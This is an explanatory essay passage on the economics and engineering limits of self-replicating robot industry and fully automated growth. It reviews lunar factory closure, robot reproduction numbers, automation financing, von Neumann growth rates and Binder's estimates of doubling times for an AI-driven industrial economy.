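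In the NASA plan for the Moon, the number of factories doubles every working year and reaches 512 after ten, when together they produce 51,200 tonnes a year. At 96% closure, they would need about 2,000 tonnes of parts from Earth that year, 20 times the weight of the original seed.

### Why the last few per cent matter

Freitas and Gilbreath show that the amount of soil a lunar factory must process can rise steeply as it approaches full closure. For three different mixes of materials, the factory could supply more than 90% of what it needed by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory designed to use only 18 chemical elements, and almost 3,000 for a mix like that of American industry, with 84 elements. The difference comes from rare elements, which a factory needs in small amounts but can get only by processing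 a lot of soil. Designers can therefore raise closure by simplifying the machines to use fewer elements, as well as by adding new machines.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposed starting with equipment that can't fully copy itself. The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It makes a cruder second generation, and later generations gradually become more capable while Earth keeps supplying what they can't make.

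Electronics make up about 5% of the weight of that first set. In the model, the third generation makes 90% of its electronics on the Moon, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth 100%. The table shows how much machinery one imported tonne could support at each stage if electronics stayed at 5% of the weight and everything else came from the Moon.

| Electronics made on the Moon | Imports as a share of weight | Machinery per imported tonne |
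|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20 tonnes |
| 90% | 0.5% | 200 tonnes |
| 95% | 0.25% | 400 tonnes |
| 99% | 0.05% | 2,000 tonnes |
| All | 0 | No limit |

Going from 90% to 99% raises the limit tenfold, although the imports it replaces make up less than half a per cent of the machinery's weight. If the industry can't make its own electronics, or even just its own computer chips, the weight it has to bring from Earth grows exponentially along with it.

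With slower growth, Metzger and colleagues calculate that launching 12 tonnes could lead to 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. With faster growth, launching 41 tonnes could lead to about 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. These results help show how imports limit growth, but they are weak evidence that such an industry is feasible, because the percentages for electronics are assumed targets and no parts list shows how a lunar factory would reach them.

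The plan also needs people for a long time. Operators on Earth control the first robots, and the industry needs more of these operators as it grows, until the robots can work alone. Freitas and Gilbreath would call this a lack of information closure, because outsiders supply some of the control. A factory could therefore make all its own parts and still have a large human share.

Weight is a poor guide to the human share. If electronics contained half of the embodied labour in a robot, a chain that made everything except the electronics would have 95% closure by weight but still depend on outsiders for half of the human work.

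On Earth, a chain that buys its chips can outbid other customers for a while, and chipmakers can build more factories. Its growth slows once it uses a large share of the world's chips and needs more than chipmakers can add. The chain also doesn't have to make everything at every site. Metzger and colleagues expect one lunar laboratory to make chips for all the others, and a chain on Earth could make all its chips in one factory, as long as that factory grew with the chain.

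### When robots can take over robot making

A factory that can make all its parts may still use too much effort to make them. In *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021), robot makers combine machinery with tasks that people or robots can do. The paper's self-replication condition is met if robots could do all these tasks and still produce more robot work than they used up, if machinery were almost free.

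Their simplest example has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between machinery and tasks. If k is machinery, r is the robot work that goes in and ν (nu) is the amount of human work that one unit of robot work can replace, then the robot work that comes out is

1/[0.5/k + 0.5/(νr)]

With unlimited machinery, the first term in the brackets disappears and output becomes 2νr. If ν is 0.4, each unit of robot work produces only 0.8 units, so a stock of robots that made robots would gradually shrink. If ν is 0.6, each unit produces up to 1.2. The condition therefore holds when ν is above 0.5, which means robots can meet it even if they are worse than people at the work.

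ν must be higher when machinery is a poorer replacement for the tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, the corrected average that Gechert and colleagues found for capital and labour, ν must exceed about 0.74 if the rest of the example is unchanged. Under fixed proportions it must exceed 1, and with an elasticity of 1 or more, any ν above zero is enough.

Passing the test narrowly may make little difference for a long time. In the same example with ν at 0.6, robot work is so expensive to produce that wages have to reach about 110 times the rent on a unit of machinery before robots are cheaper than people, compared with about six times when ν is 1.

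If the condition holds, the price of robot work can't rise without limit relative to the price of machinery, so growing industries that run short of people can afford to replace them. If the condition fails, people remain indispensable in robot making, so rising wages make robots more expensive, which slows automation everywhere else. Ray and Mookherjee show that, under fairly broad conditions, workers' share of national income then never falls towards zero.

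The condition is milder than the runaway growth some models predict. In an earlier version of the paper, Ray and Mookherjee (2020) distinguish it from a singularity in which output per person becomes infinite within a finite time.

The weak point is the assumption that robots can do every task at some level of quality. If every robot needs a wiring harness and no robot can be built to fit one, then ν is zero for that task and the condition fails, however good robots are at the other tasks. Robot makers could still avoid this by redesigning the robot to eliminate the task.

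### How many robots one robot can build

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, describe the same problem in terms of births and deaths. Suppose the average humanoid works for five years, so a fifth of the stock retires each year. If building a new robot takes two robot-years of work, counting everything from mining to assembly, each robot can build 2.5 others in its lifetime. If it takes almost seven robot-years, each robot can build only 0.75, and the stock shrinks unless robots also come from another source.

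Their production–feedback number is

P = (r_A/δ_A) × exp(K_R × a)

Here r_A is the number of new robots that each robot builds per year when there are few robots, δ_A is the fraction that retires each year, and a is the number of robots in billions. K_R describes whether robots become more or less productive as their number grows. If K_R is zero, the last factor is 1 and P is r_A/δ_A.

| Robots built per robot per year | Fraction retiring per year | P | Change in the stock |
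|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.75 | Shrinks by 5% a year |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | Stays the same |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | Grows by 30% a year |

At 30% a year, the stock doubles in a little over two years. Growth is self-sustaining only when P is above 1, because each generation of robots must more than replace itself.

Durability matters as much as speed. If the robots in the first row lasted ten years instead of five, P would rise to 1.5 without any improvement in how they work. Lee's robots with elbow motors that last a week would each have to build another robot every week to keep the number steady.

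The lunar plans have the same problem. In the model by Metzger and colleagues, the first set of equipment includes eight printers that run 70% of the time and each make half a kilogram of parts an hour. At that rate, they need about four months to print the weight of the whole set. But the first local metals are poor, so the next machines have to be 2.5 times as heavy, and printing them takes more than nine months. At 0.1 kilograms an hour, near the speed of commercial printers then, it would take about four years. If the equipment lasted only three years, the industry would shrink even if it could make every part.

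Robots can greatly increase their own stock even when P is below 1. Suppose factories run by people add 100,000 robots a year, and each robot lasts five years. If the robots build nothing, their number levels off at 500,000. If P is 0.75, it levels off at 2 million. In general, the stock levels off at 1/(1 − P) times what it would be if robots built none, so a P of 0.95 would make it 20 times as large. Robots would then be building most of the new robots, but the stock would still depend on the 100,000 a year from factories run by people.

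The other parameter, K_R, can change the result as the stock grows. It could be positive if larger factories let each robot produce more, or negative if good ore or energy became scarce. With K_R at −0.1 and the figures in the last row of the table, growth stops at about 9.2 billion robots. With K_R at +0.1 and the figures in the first row, the robots can't sustain themselves until there are about 2.9 billion, after which their growth is self-reinforcing.

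Zaccone and colleagues divide the possibilities into four regimes.

| Regime | Who builds new robots | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Externally manufactured | Almost entirely industry run by people | It depends on that industry |
| Robot-assisted | Mainly industry run by people, with noticeable help from robots | It grows faster, but still depends on people |
| Self-sustaining but saturated | Robots can replace their own losses | It levels off as each robot becomes less productive |
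| Self-amplifying | Robots can more than replace their own losses | It grows until something outside the model stops it |

Today's humanoids belong in the first regime, since they do little more than move goods in the factories that make them.

P can't be determined from the share of robots that other robots build. In the paper's main scenario, industry run by people adds about 5.7 million humanoids a year when 10 million are in use. If each existing robot also built half a robot a year, robots would add 5 million, fewer than people-run industry. But P would be 2.5, so the stock would keep growing even if people then stopped building robots.

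None of this predicts when P will pass 1. Zaccone and colleagues fitted the people-run part of their model to a scenario with 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and a billion in 2050. No data exist for fitting the part in which robots build robots, so their estimates of when robots might outnumber people depend on assumed values. Across a wide range of assumptions, r_A typically had to be about twice δ_A for robots to outnumber people by 2100.

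r_A also combines the separate steps of the chain into a single number. Robots could each assemble 100 robots a year and still have an r_A near zero if they can't make the chips. Zaccone and colleagues acknowledge that full autonomy would require several linked production chains to become self-sufficient, so a measurement from an assembly hall would be little help in estimating P.

### Paying for more machines

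Even if machines can reproduce themselves, their owners may not pay for it. Lasting growth in Ray and Mookherjee's model also requires some households to be patient enough to keep saving. If machines return 8% a year after accounting for wear, a household that is content with 5% will keep buying more, while one that wants 10% would rather consume.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation no longer needs workers' savings. They use the term "artificial labour" for AI and robots that do people's work but that owners can buy and accumulate like other capital. Automation breakaway is the point at which saving from the income of physical capital and artificial labour covers the full cost of continuing to automate. The condition is that the surplus B is at least zero:

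B = s_K × Y_K + s_A × Y_A − C

Y_K is the income from physical capital and Y_A is the income from artificial labour. Owners save a fraction s_K of the first and s_A of the second. C is the cost of replacing worn-out machines, maintaining the AI and automating further tasks at a required pace.

The surplus can increase even if output falls. The table applies their production formula to an economy where the share of automated tasks rises from 40% to 50%. Artificial labour is somewhat scarce, with 0.8 units for each unit of human labour, so spreading it over more tasks lowers output slightly. Owners save 60% of their income, and the last cost figures are assumptions. All numbers are rounded.

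| | 40% automated | 50% automated |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 98.5 |
| Income from physical capital | 30 | 29.5 |
| Income from artificial labour | 26.1 | 32.5 |
| Wages | 43.9 | 36.4 |
| Owners' saving | 33.7 | 37.2 |
| Cost of continuing automation | 35 | 36 |
| Surplus | −1.3 | +1.2 |

Before the change, continued automation depends partly on workers' savings. Afterwards, owners' savings alone can finance it, because income has moved from workers to owners, who in this example save enough of it to outweigh the smaller output and the higher cost. The economy as a whole is a little poorer, and people still do half of the tasks.

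It is less clear why anyone would automate in a way that lowers output. Firms normally switch to machines because they are cheaper, and competition should steer scarce machines to the tasks where they help most. Edhan and Hellman assume the required pace of automation rather than derive it from firms' decisions. A government or company might automate this way for strategic reasons, but the result seems doubtful as a description of ordinary markets. Automation that raises output can also produce breakaway and seems the more likely route.

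For breakaway to last, saving from machine income also has to rise at least as fast as the cost of automation, or the surplus disappears. In the simplest version of the model, automating another 1% of all tasks costs five times as much when people do 10% of them as when they do 50%, because the remaining tasks are harder. The yearly cost stays the same if engineers automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year instead of a constant number. That pace would still shrink the human share steadily, as lasting growth requires.

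Workers can keep saving as artificial labour accumulates. If owners add more of it to tasks that are already automated, their saving always rises, but wages can rise too. In the model, when physical capital receives 30% of income, extra artificial labour lowers total wages only if its elasticity of substitution with human labour is above about 3.3. Wages fall in the table because tasks move from people to machines.

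An economy that has not reached breakaway can still automate quickly, because workers' pension funds can buy robot factories as easily as rich owners can. The breakaway condition becomes important if automation cuts wages so much that workers stop saving before income from machines can fund investment in their place. Edhan and Hellman find that an investor who expects this may start to rely less on workers' savings while they are still useful.

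### Why there may be two resting points

Edhan and Hellman keep each group's saving rate fixed. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) assumes that owners save more as they become richer, and finds that the same economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of capital.

Capital is worth keeping only if it earns enough to cover wear and give its owners the return they want. Each unit normally earns less as capital becomes more plentiful. But AI capital also does the work of people, so for a while owners can add machines and artificial workers together without lowering what each unit earns. Richer owners also accept a smaller return. The table uses invented numbers in a simplified version of the model, with wear of 5% a year.

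| Capital | What it pays | What it has to pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 12.5% | 12.5% | Stays there |
| 50 | 11% | 11.7% | Shrinks back to 33 |
| 67 | 11% | 11% | Tipping point |
| 150 | 11% | 9% | Keeps growing |

Above 67 units, capital grows until the economy can't use any more AI, for example because it lacks data or power. The payout then starts to fall again, and capital settles at a much higher level. Wages are also higher there than at the low level, although workers receive a smaller share of income.

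In the model, an economy that starts with 33 units of capital doesn't get past the tipping point by itself if investors judge returns correctly. Excessive optimism can carry it across, because when investors overestimate what AI capital will earn, share prices rise and companies build more. If investors recognise their mistake when capital has reached 50 units, capital shrinks back. If they recognise it at 80, share prices fall but capital continues to grow. An investment boom can therefore leave the economy permanently richer even if those who bought shares at the highest prices lose money.

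The second resting point exists only if owners' saving responds strongly enough to their wealth. If owners always required an 8% return after wear, capital would have to earn 13% before wear however much of it there was, and the example would have only the low resting point. Caballero's paper shows how a boom could have lasting effects, but we can't tell from it whether the present boom is large enough to have them.

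Workers in this model save nothing, so owners pay for all investment at the low level too. At that level, owners save just enough to replace what wears out. Financing investment without workers' savings is therefore not enough for growth. Owners must also expect more benefit from new machines than from consumption or other uses of their money.

### One chain, several limits

Suppose a chain has 10,000 robots, of which 2,000 wear out each year. A robot costs $50,000 to build and earns its owner $20,000 a year. The chain buys its chips from an outside supplier that can provide enough for 3,000 robots a year. The number of robots the chain builds each year is the lowest of three limits: how many the existing robots can make, how many the owners can pay for from the robots' earnings, and how many the supplier can provide chips for.

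| Case | Robots can make | Owners can pay for | Chips allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow robots (0.15 a year each), owners save 80% | 1,500 | 3,200 | 3,000 | Shrinks |
| Fast robots (0.5 a year each), owners save 40% | 5,000 | 1,600 | 3,000 | Shrinks |
| Fast robots, owners save 80% | 5,000 | 3,200 | 3,000 | Grows, then stops at 15,000 |
| The same, but the chain makes its own chips | 5,000 | 3,200 | No limit | Grows by 12% a year |

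In the first case, the robots are too slow to maintain their numbers, although there is enough money and enough chips. In the second, the number of robots could grow by 30% a year, but their owners consume too much of the income, so the stock shrinks unless outside investors provide money. In the third, 3,000 of the 15,000 robots wear out each year, and replacing them uses the whole supply of chips.

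The last chain can supply, reproduce and finance itself, as long as each robot keeps earning $20,000. It grows much more slowly than its robots could reproduce, because money is now the tightest limit. Raising P further would not speed this up unless it also made robots cheaper or more profitable.

A limited supply of human labour could still stop this growth. If every new robot needed a week of an electrician's time, 100 electricians working 50 weeks a year would be fully occupied after about four years.

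## How fast a fully automated chain could grow

If machines did the electricians' work as well, the chain would need no people, and its growth would depend on how fast it could reproduce its own machines, buildings and materials. Estimates of that speed assume the human share is zero at every step, including repairs, construction and chip making.

### The von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate. The simplest case is an economy with one good that serves as both material and equipment. Suppose making one unit a year uses up 0.5 units as material and requires 0.8 units of equipment, of which 0.064 units wear out each year. That leaves 0.436 units for new equipment, so the stock grows at 0.436/0.8 = 0.545 a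 year and doubles in about 1.3 years. Because this growth compounds continuously, the economy is 72% larger after a year.

For many products, the same calculation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of yearly outputs, and A is Leontief's table of materials. B contains the equipment and buildings each industry holds per unit of yearly output, D contains the yearly replacements, and g is the growth rate. Everything the economy makes becomes material for other products (Ax), replaces something that wore out (Dx) or adds to capital (gBx), which leaves nothing for people to consume.

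Growth also depends on the mix of industries, and the von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the best mix. In the earlier chain of machines and steel, each machine took two tonnes of steel. Suppose the whole chain runs without people, machines last five years, the machine works needs one machine for each machine it makes a year, and the steelworks needs half a machine for each yearly tonne. With 100 machines in each plant, the chain makes 100 new machines a year. Forty replace old ones and 60 add to the stock of 200, so the stock grows by 30% a year. If 150 of the 200 machines were in the steelworks, the other 50 could make only 50 new ones a year, and the stock would at first grow by 5% a year.

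### American industry without workers

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this equation to American tables for 2017 covering 398 industries. Binder combined them with official figures on the industries' equipment and buildings, and added the public roads, water systems and power plants they depend on. If labour were free and plants kept their present hours, the economy could grow at 0.61 a year and double in 1.1 years.

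The earlier example economy, with capital worth three years of output, would grow at only about 0.28 a year if it reinvested everything. A likely reason Binder's economy grows faster is that it builds hardly any homes, shops or hospitals, which hold a lot of the capital in ordinary economies. Its output shifts towards machinery, which rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and construction, which rises from 4.7% to 19.5%.

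Labour would still cost something, because the economy has to build robots and computers to replace its workers. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and, by working around the clock, does the work of about four people. He also assumes that a server, with its share of a data centre, costs $425,000 and does the thinking for about 130 people. Replacing each manual worker would therefore take roughly $7,500 of robot and $3,300 of computing, compared with yearly pay of $70,000. The table shows annual growth rates.

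| How much plants run | Free labour | Robots and computers | Ten times the cost | Doubling time with robots and computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| At full capacity in present shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 1 year |
| Day and night, with stops for upkeep | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 11 months |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 7 months |

Longer hours speed up growth because the same machines make more. A robot economy would probably fall between the last two rows, since robots could do maintenance quickly but tools would still wear out and furnaces would still need to cool. Binder assumes that machines wear out at the same yearly rate however much they are used. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate with free labour would be about 0.025 lower in the third row and 0.09 lower in the fourth.

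Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 OECD countries, using cruder data on 45 industries, and the United States had a rate of 0.54, the same as the average. Leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data looked unreliable, the rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. These are all fairly rich countries. Binder could not find detailed enough tables for developing countries, where industry uses more labour and less machinery.

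### Poorer ore and scarcer oil

Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use. Doubling the stock of machines and buildings would therefore take about as much copper as all past mining produced, and miners have already dug much of the best ore. Ore today contains about 0.5% copper on average. Binder estimates that ore at the poorer mines would contain 0.37% once the economy had doubled and 0.15% once it had reached ten times its present size. Mines would have to dig and grind more rock for each tonne of copper, so they would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne as today with 0.37% ore and 3.3 times as much with 0.15% ore.

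This would hardly slow the whole economy, because mining is a small part of it. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much capital per tonne, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. That test doesn't cover mining rock with less than about 0.1% copper, where the metal is usually locked inside the crystals of ordinary minerals and could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract. Manufacturers would probably switch to aluminium well before then. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one for the same current, but it weighs half as much and the metal is far more abundant.

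Oil is a tighter limit. People have extracted 1,572 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion more are recoverable. Binder estimates that building an economy twice the present size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and one five times the size would take at least 2,500 billion, more than the recoverable supply. Natural gas would last much longer and coal longer still, but burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

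A growing economy would therefore have to replace most of its fossil fuels within a few doublings. The table shows how this affects growth when plants run day and night except for maintenance. The nuclear and solar rows use projected costs for 2030.

| Energy supply | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Today's mix, with five times the capital for oil and gas | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
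| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Solar and nuclear plants slow growth because they need more capital for each unit of power. Much of the slowdown from solar comes from the batteries, since panels alone would allow growth of 0.68 a year. Four hours of storage will not last through a night, so an all-solar grid would need more batteries and grow even more slowly. A mixture of sources should allow faster growth.

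### Waiting for factories to open

Materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. This costs little when the economy grows slowly, but an economy that doubles every year gives up a doubling for each year it waits. In the one-good economy, the growth rate g with a delay satisfies

g × exp(g × τ) = g₀

where g₀ is the growth rate without a delay and τ (tau) is the delay in years. A one-year delay lowers growth from 0.545 to 0.375. Delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. If machines improved enough to double g₀ to 1.09, growth with the same delay would rise only to 0.60.

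The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders install the last materials just before the factory opens. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months. If buildings had an average delay of six months and equipment had none, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.68. With a two-year delay, it would fall to 0.49, so slow construction could reduce growth as much as a change of energy supply.

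### What people consume

No society is likely to reinvest everything it makes. In the one-good economy, if people consumed half of the 0.436 units left after materials and wear, growth would halve to 0.27. Their consumption would grow at the same rate as everything else. Binder estimates that a fully automated American economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

To estimate how much people would choose to consume, economists often imagine a planner who weighs consumption now against consumption later. The planner's growth rate is

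g = (g₀ − ρ)/η

where g₀ is the maximum rate. The discount rate ρ (rho) is how much less people value consumption for each year they wait. The other number, η (eta), describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and most estimates put it between 1 and 2. Binder's results fit an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 10% a year. An economy that could grow at 0.95 a year would then grow at 0.57.

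Competition might push growth closer to the maximum. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.80 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. A government that feared its rival would have a strong reason to hold consumption down.

### The combined estimate

The table adds these effects one at a time. It assumes that mines and oil and gas fields need twice as much capital, and that delays average six months for buildings and one month for equipment.

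| Growth per year | Present hours | Day and night, with upkeep | Every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| After consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Before subtracting consumption, the economy would double in 1.2 years if plants ran day and night with stops for upkeep, and in nine months if they never stopped. After subtracting consumption, the doubling times would be about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

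The allowance for energy looks too small for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder doubles mining costs to account for both a cleaner grid and poorer ore, but this reduces growth only to 0.70, whereas the separate calculation gives 0.50 for nuclear power and 0.45 for solar with batteries. Applying roughly the same delays and consumption to the solar case gives growth of about 0.4 a year before consumption and 0.2 after it, so the economy would double in 1.7 or 3.5 years. Both are much slower than doubling in one year, but still many times faster than any large economy has grown for long.

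### Two other routes to a similar answer

Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought also puts the initial doubling time of a robot economy at about a year with present physical technology. Economist Robin Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* found a doubling time of 18 months in a model where computers become cheap enough to replace people in any job. Growth in that model rises from 4.3% a year to 45%.

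Hanson's result is similar to Binder's mostly by coincidence. Hanson assumes diminishing returns even when machines and workers increase together, and gets fast growth because the price of computers halves every two years. If computer prices stopped falling in his model, growth after full automation would fall back to 4.3% a year. Binder assumes no technical progress, but doubling every input doubles output, so the economy can keep growing at a steady rate. Hanson's model also leaves out wear and construction delays, and a 20% increase in the importance of each input cuts the doubling time to less than six months, so the model is weak support for any particular number.

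Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if research were not automated. The growth rate depends on how much capital it takes to produce more capital, so detailed industrial data is useful for estimating it.

### Methods that suit robots

Companies chose today's production methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. With robots and fast growth, they would choose differently. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster the economy could grow with other methods that already exist or that industry once used.

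Some savings are fairly certain, because a company without staff needs no offices, payroll department or drivers' cabs. Other savings, such as those from making factories more productive, are harder to measure. The best tenth of factories in a typical industry produce roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average factory, and Binder assumes AI could close about a third of that gap.

Equipment could also be lighter and cheaper if it didn't have to last as long. In an economy that doubles every year, there are about 1,000 times as many machines after ten years, so it matters little whether an original machine still works. And since robots would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, companies could use more robot labour and less other equipment.

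If labour were free, the American production methods of 1947 would allow growth more than twice as fast as those of 2017, because companies have since replaced workers with machinery. An old steel mill with 50 workers and simple equipment may suit a robot economy better than a modern one with five workers and far more equipment. Binder found 97 industries whose products were comparable across the years, then had a computer choose the best methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017.

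| Methods | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Today's, without the things only people need | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, with old methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Today's, with all four changes | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 months |
| Old methods for all 97 industries, with three of the changes | 1.69 to 1.84 | 5 months |

These rates account for robots, computers and shortened construction delays, but not for consumption or poorer ore. Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

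The second and third rows are the most convincing, because removing offices requires no new engineering and the old methods in the third row made goods that statisticians can count in tonnes or kilowatt-hours. The higher figures depend partly on how far engineers could lighten each type of equipment, and Binder took those limits from the language model Claude, without measurements to support them. If people consumed as much as in the planner's formula, even an economy that could grow at 1.12 a year would take about a year to double.

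### How fast the power supply could grow

Building a power plant takes energy, so the power supply can only expand as fast as its energy payback time allows. This is the time a plant needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if all the panels' energy went into making more panels, their number could grow by at most 10% a day, doubling in about a week.

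Present solar plants are far from that. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that a power industry using them has a payback time of 1.6 years, counting all of its own output that it uses through its suppliers. No other major industry takes nearly as long, and machine-tool makers need only about a month. An economy without offices and other human needs could grow at 1.15 a year with today's energy supply, but only at 0.48 if it ran on these solar plants.

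Binder then designs a solar power system that could reproduce quickly. Machines would roll out panels of thin plastic film, with light-absorbing layers of a crystal called perovskite, and staple them to the ground. The panels would last only a year, which is long enough because the economy would have made many times more of them by then. Batteries would store power by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. With 1,000 km of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it.

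That figure leaves out the factories. An aluminium smelter, for example, has to run for about 16 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. If the factories are only days old on average, building them accounts for a large part of the energy needed to make each panel. Including that energy, and the time it takes to build the factories and process the materials, gives a doubling time of 16 days. The doubling time stays between ten days and a month across several designs and with up to 12 days of transport between steps.

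Several parts of this design are unproven. Nobody makes such panels at scale, and the battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out when the system reached about 100 terawatts, roughly five times the present world energy supply. However, seawater contains more iodine, and other panel designs could avoid caesium.

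Faster power would also have a limited effect on the rest of the economy. With today's methods for everything else, even free energy would raise growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, so doubling would still take more than five months. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips may be harder to speed up than power because their supply chains are longer. A doubling time of a few weeks is possible in theory for a power system, but it is not an estimate for the whole economy.

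### How far to trust the data

*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That criticism is fair, because the tables record what industries use, and we can't infer from them whether robots will ever fit wiring harnesses or repair pumps. Binder accepts that full automation may not happen, but regards that as a question about technology rather than economics.

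The data could mislead because the tables describe average existing plants, while growth depends on new ones. Official statistics value equipment after subtracting past wear, so a machine halfway through its life may count for half of what it cost. If it still produces as much as a new one, the statistics understate the capital a new factory needs. Suppose the equipment in the one-good economy cost 1.2 units when new and counts as 0.8 now. Even with no wear to replace, growth would be at most 0.42 a year instead of 0.545. New factories may be better than average, which would offset some of this loss.

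The tables measure goods in dollars instead of tonnes, but price changes alone don't affect the calculated growth rate. If the price of steel doubles, the tables show twice as many dollars of steel per dollar of machinery and half as many dollars of machinery per dollar of steel, and the two changes cancel out. Problems arise when one category mixes different goods. The tables cover 398 industries, but the capital figures cover only about 70 groups, so makers of machine tools and tractors get the same amount of capital per dollar of output. If an essential industry needed far more capital than the rest of its group, it would slow growth, but the calculated rate would not reflect this.

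Using 2017 methods is probably cautious overall. However, the tables contain no robot factories, so Binder had to estimate the inputs for a robot from those of machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment. Only a very large error in this estimate would matter much, because robots make up only 1.4% of output.

Chips are a more serious worry, because their factories are complex and slow to build. Binder, replying to this objection on a forum as djbinder, argues that chip production needs only a small part of all physical capital, and that the economy can make up for long delays by building more chip factories. The arithmetic supports this for steady growth. If spending on a chip factory yields nothing for two years, an economy growing at 0.59 a year needs about three times as much capital in such factories as it would without the delay. Data centres account for only 0.5% of output,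 so the economy could afford to pay three times as much for their chips. The delay could matter much more during the transition from today's economy, when the extra factories don't exist yet.

How fast the chain could grow also depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person. Binder uses a central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, but the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, so multiplying the cost by ten tests only part of it. If replacing each worker took 100 times as much computing as Binder assumes, the equipment would cost about $330,000 instead of $3,300. Binder acknowledges that a thousandfold increase could slow growth a lot, but expects the cost of computing to keep falling. Recent prices support that expectation for tasks AI can already do, but they are weaker evidence about the cost of an AI that can run a whole mine or chip factory without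 people.

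## The change-over from today's economy

Even if machines could do every job tomorrow, output would not immediately start doubling every year. The steady growth rates above apply to an economy that mostly makes machinery, metals and buildings, while today's economy mostly makes things for people to consume. Machinery accounts for about 1% of American output and would have to reach about 17%. A cereal factory can't make lathes, so the first years would go largely into expanding the few industries that equip all the others.

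The earlier chain of machines and steel had the same problem when 150 of its 200 machines were in the steelworks. If the owners put each new machine where it is most needed, the stock grows by 5% in the first year, 23% in the second and 30% in the third, which is its steady rate.

### Starting with a few automated factories

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* begins with a simple model of the change-over. Investors set up a group of factories that need no workers. The group reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at the steady rate g, and the ordinary economy also sends it a fixed amount of new equipment each year:

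dK/dt = gK + sY₀

Y₀ is the yearly output of the ordinary economy, and s is the share of that output that goes to the automated factories. Total output has doubled once the automated factories produce as much as the ordinary economy. If z is the amount of capital per unit of yearly output, and ln is the natural logarithm, this takes

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gz/s) years

The United States invests about 13% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in physical capital. Binder finds that output would double in about five years if all of this investment went to automated factories, and in about twelve years if only 0.1% of GDP did. The table gives similar results for capital worth three years of output and also includes a case with slower growth.

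| Share of output sent to automated factories | Years to double, g = 0.6 | Years to double, g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 22.7 |

With a growth rate g of 0.6, making the initial effort 130 times smaller delays the doubling by only eight years, because the factories soon supply most of their own new equipment. Halving the growth rate can delay the doubling by longer than that.

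The five-year figure is too optimistic because it assumes that the ordinary economy keeps up its output without replacing worn-out capital. About 77 cents of every dollar Americans invest goes into such replacement. That leaves about 3% of GDP out of the 13%, and sending only that much to the automated factories would double output in just under seven years. The model also assumes that investors can get whatever equipment they want, although the ordinary economy makes few machine tools.

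### Which industries would grow first

Binder's second model accounts for that shortage by tracking 71 American industries separately. Each industry can produce only as much as its existing equipment allows, and it also needs inputs from other industries that are trying to grow. An imaginary planner decides where new equipment goes. The planner must keep consumption and net exports at today's levels, so all the extra output is available for investment.

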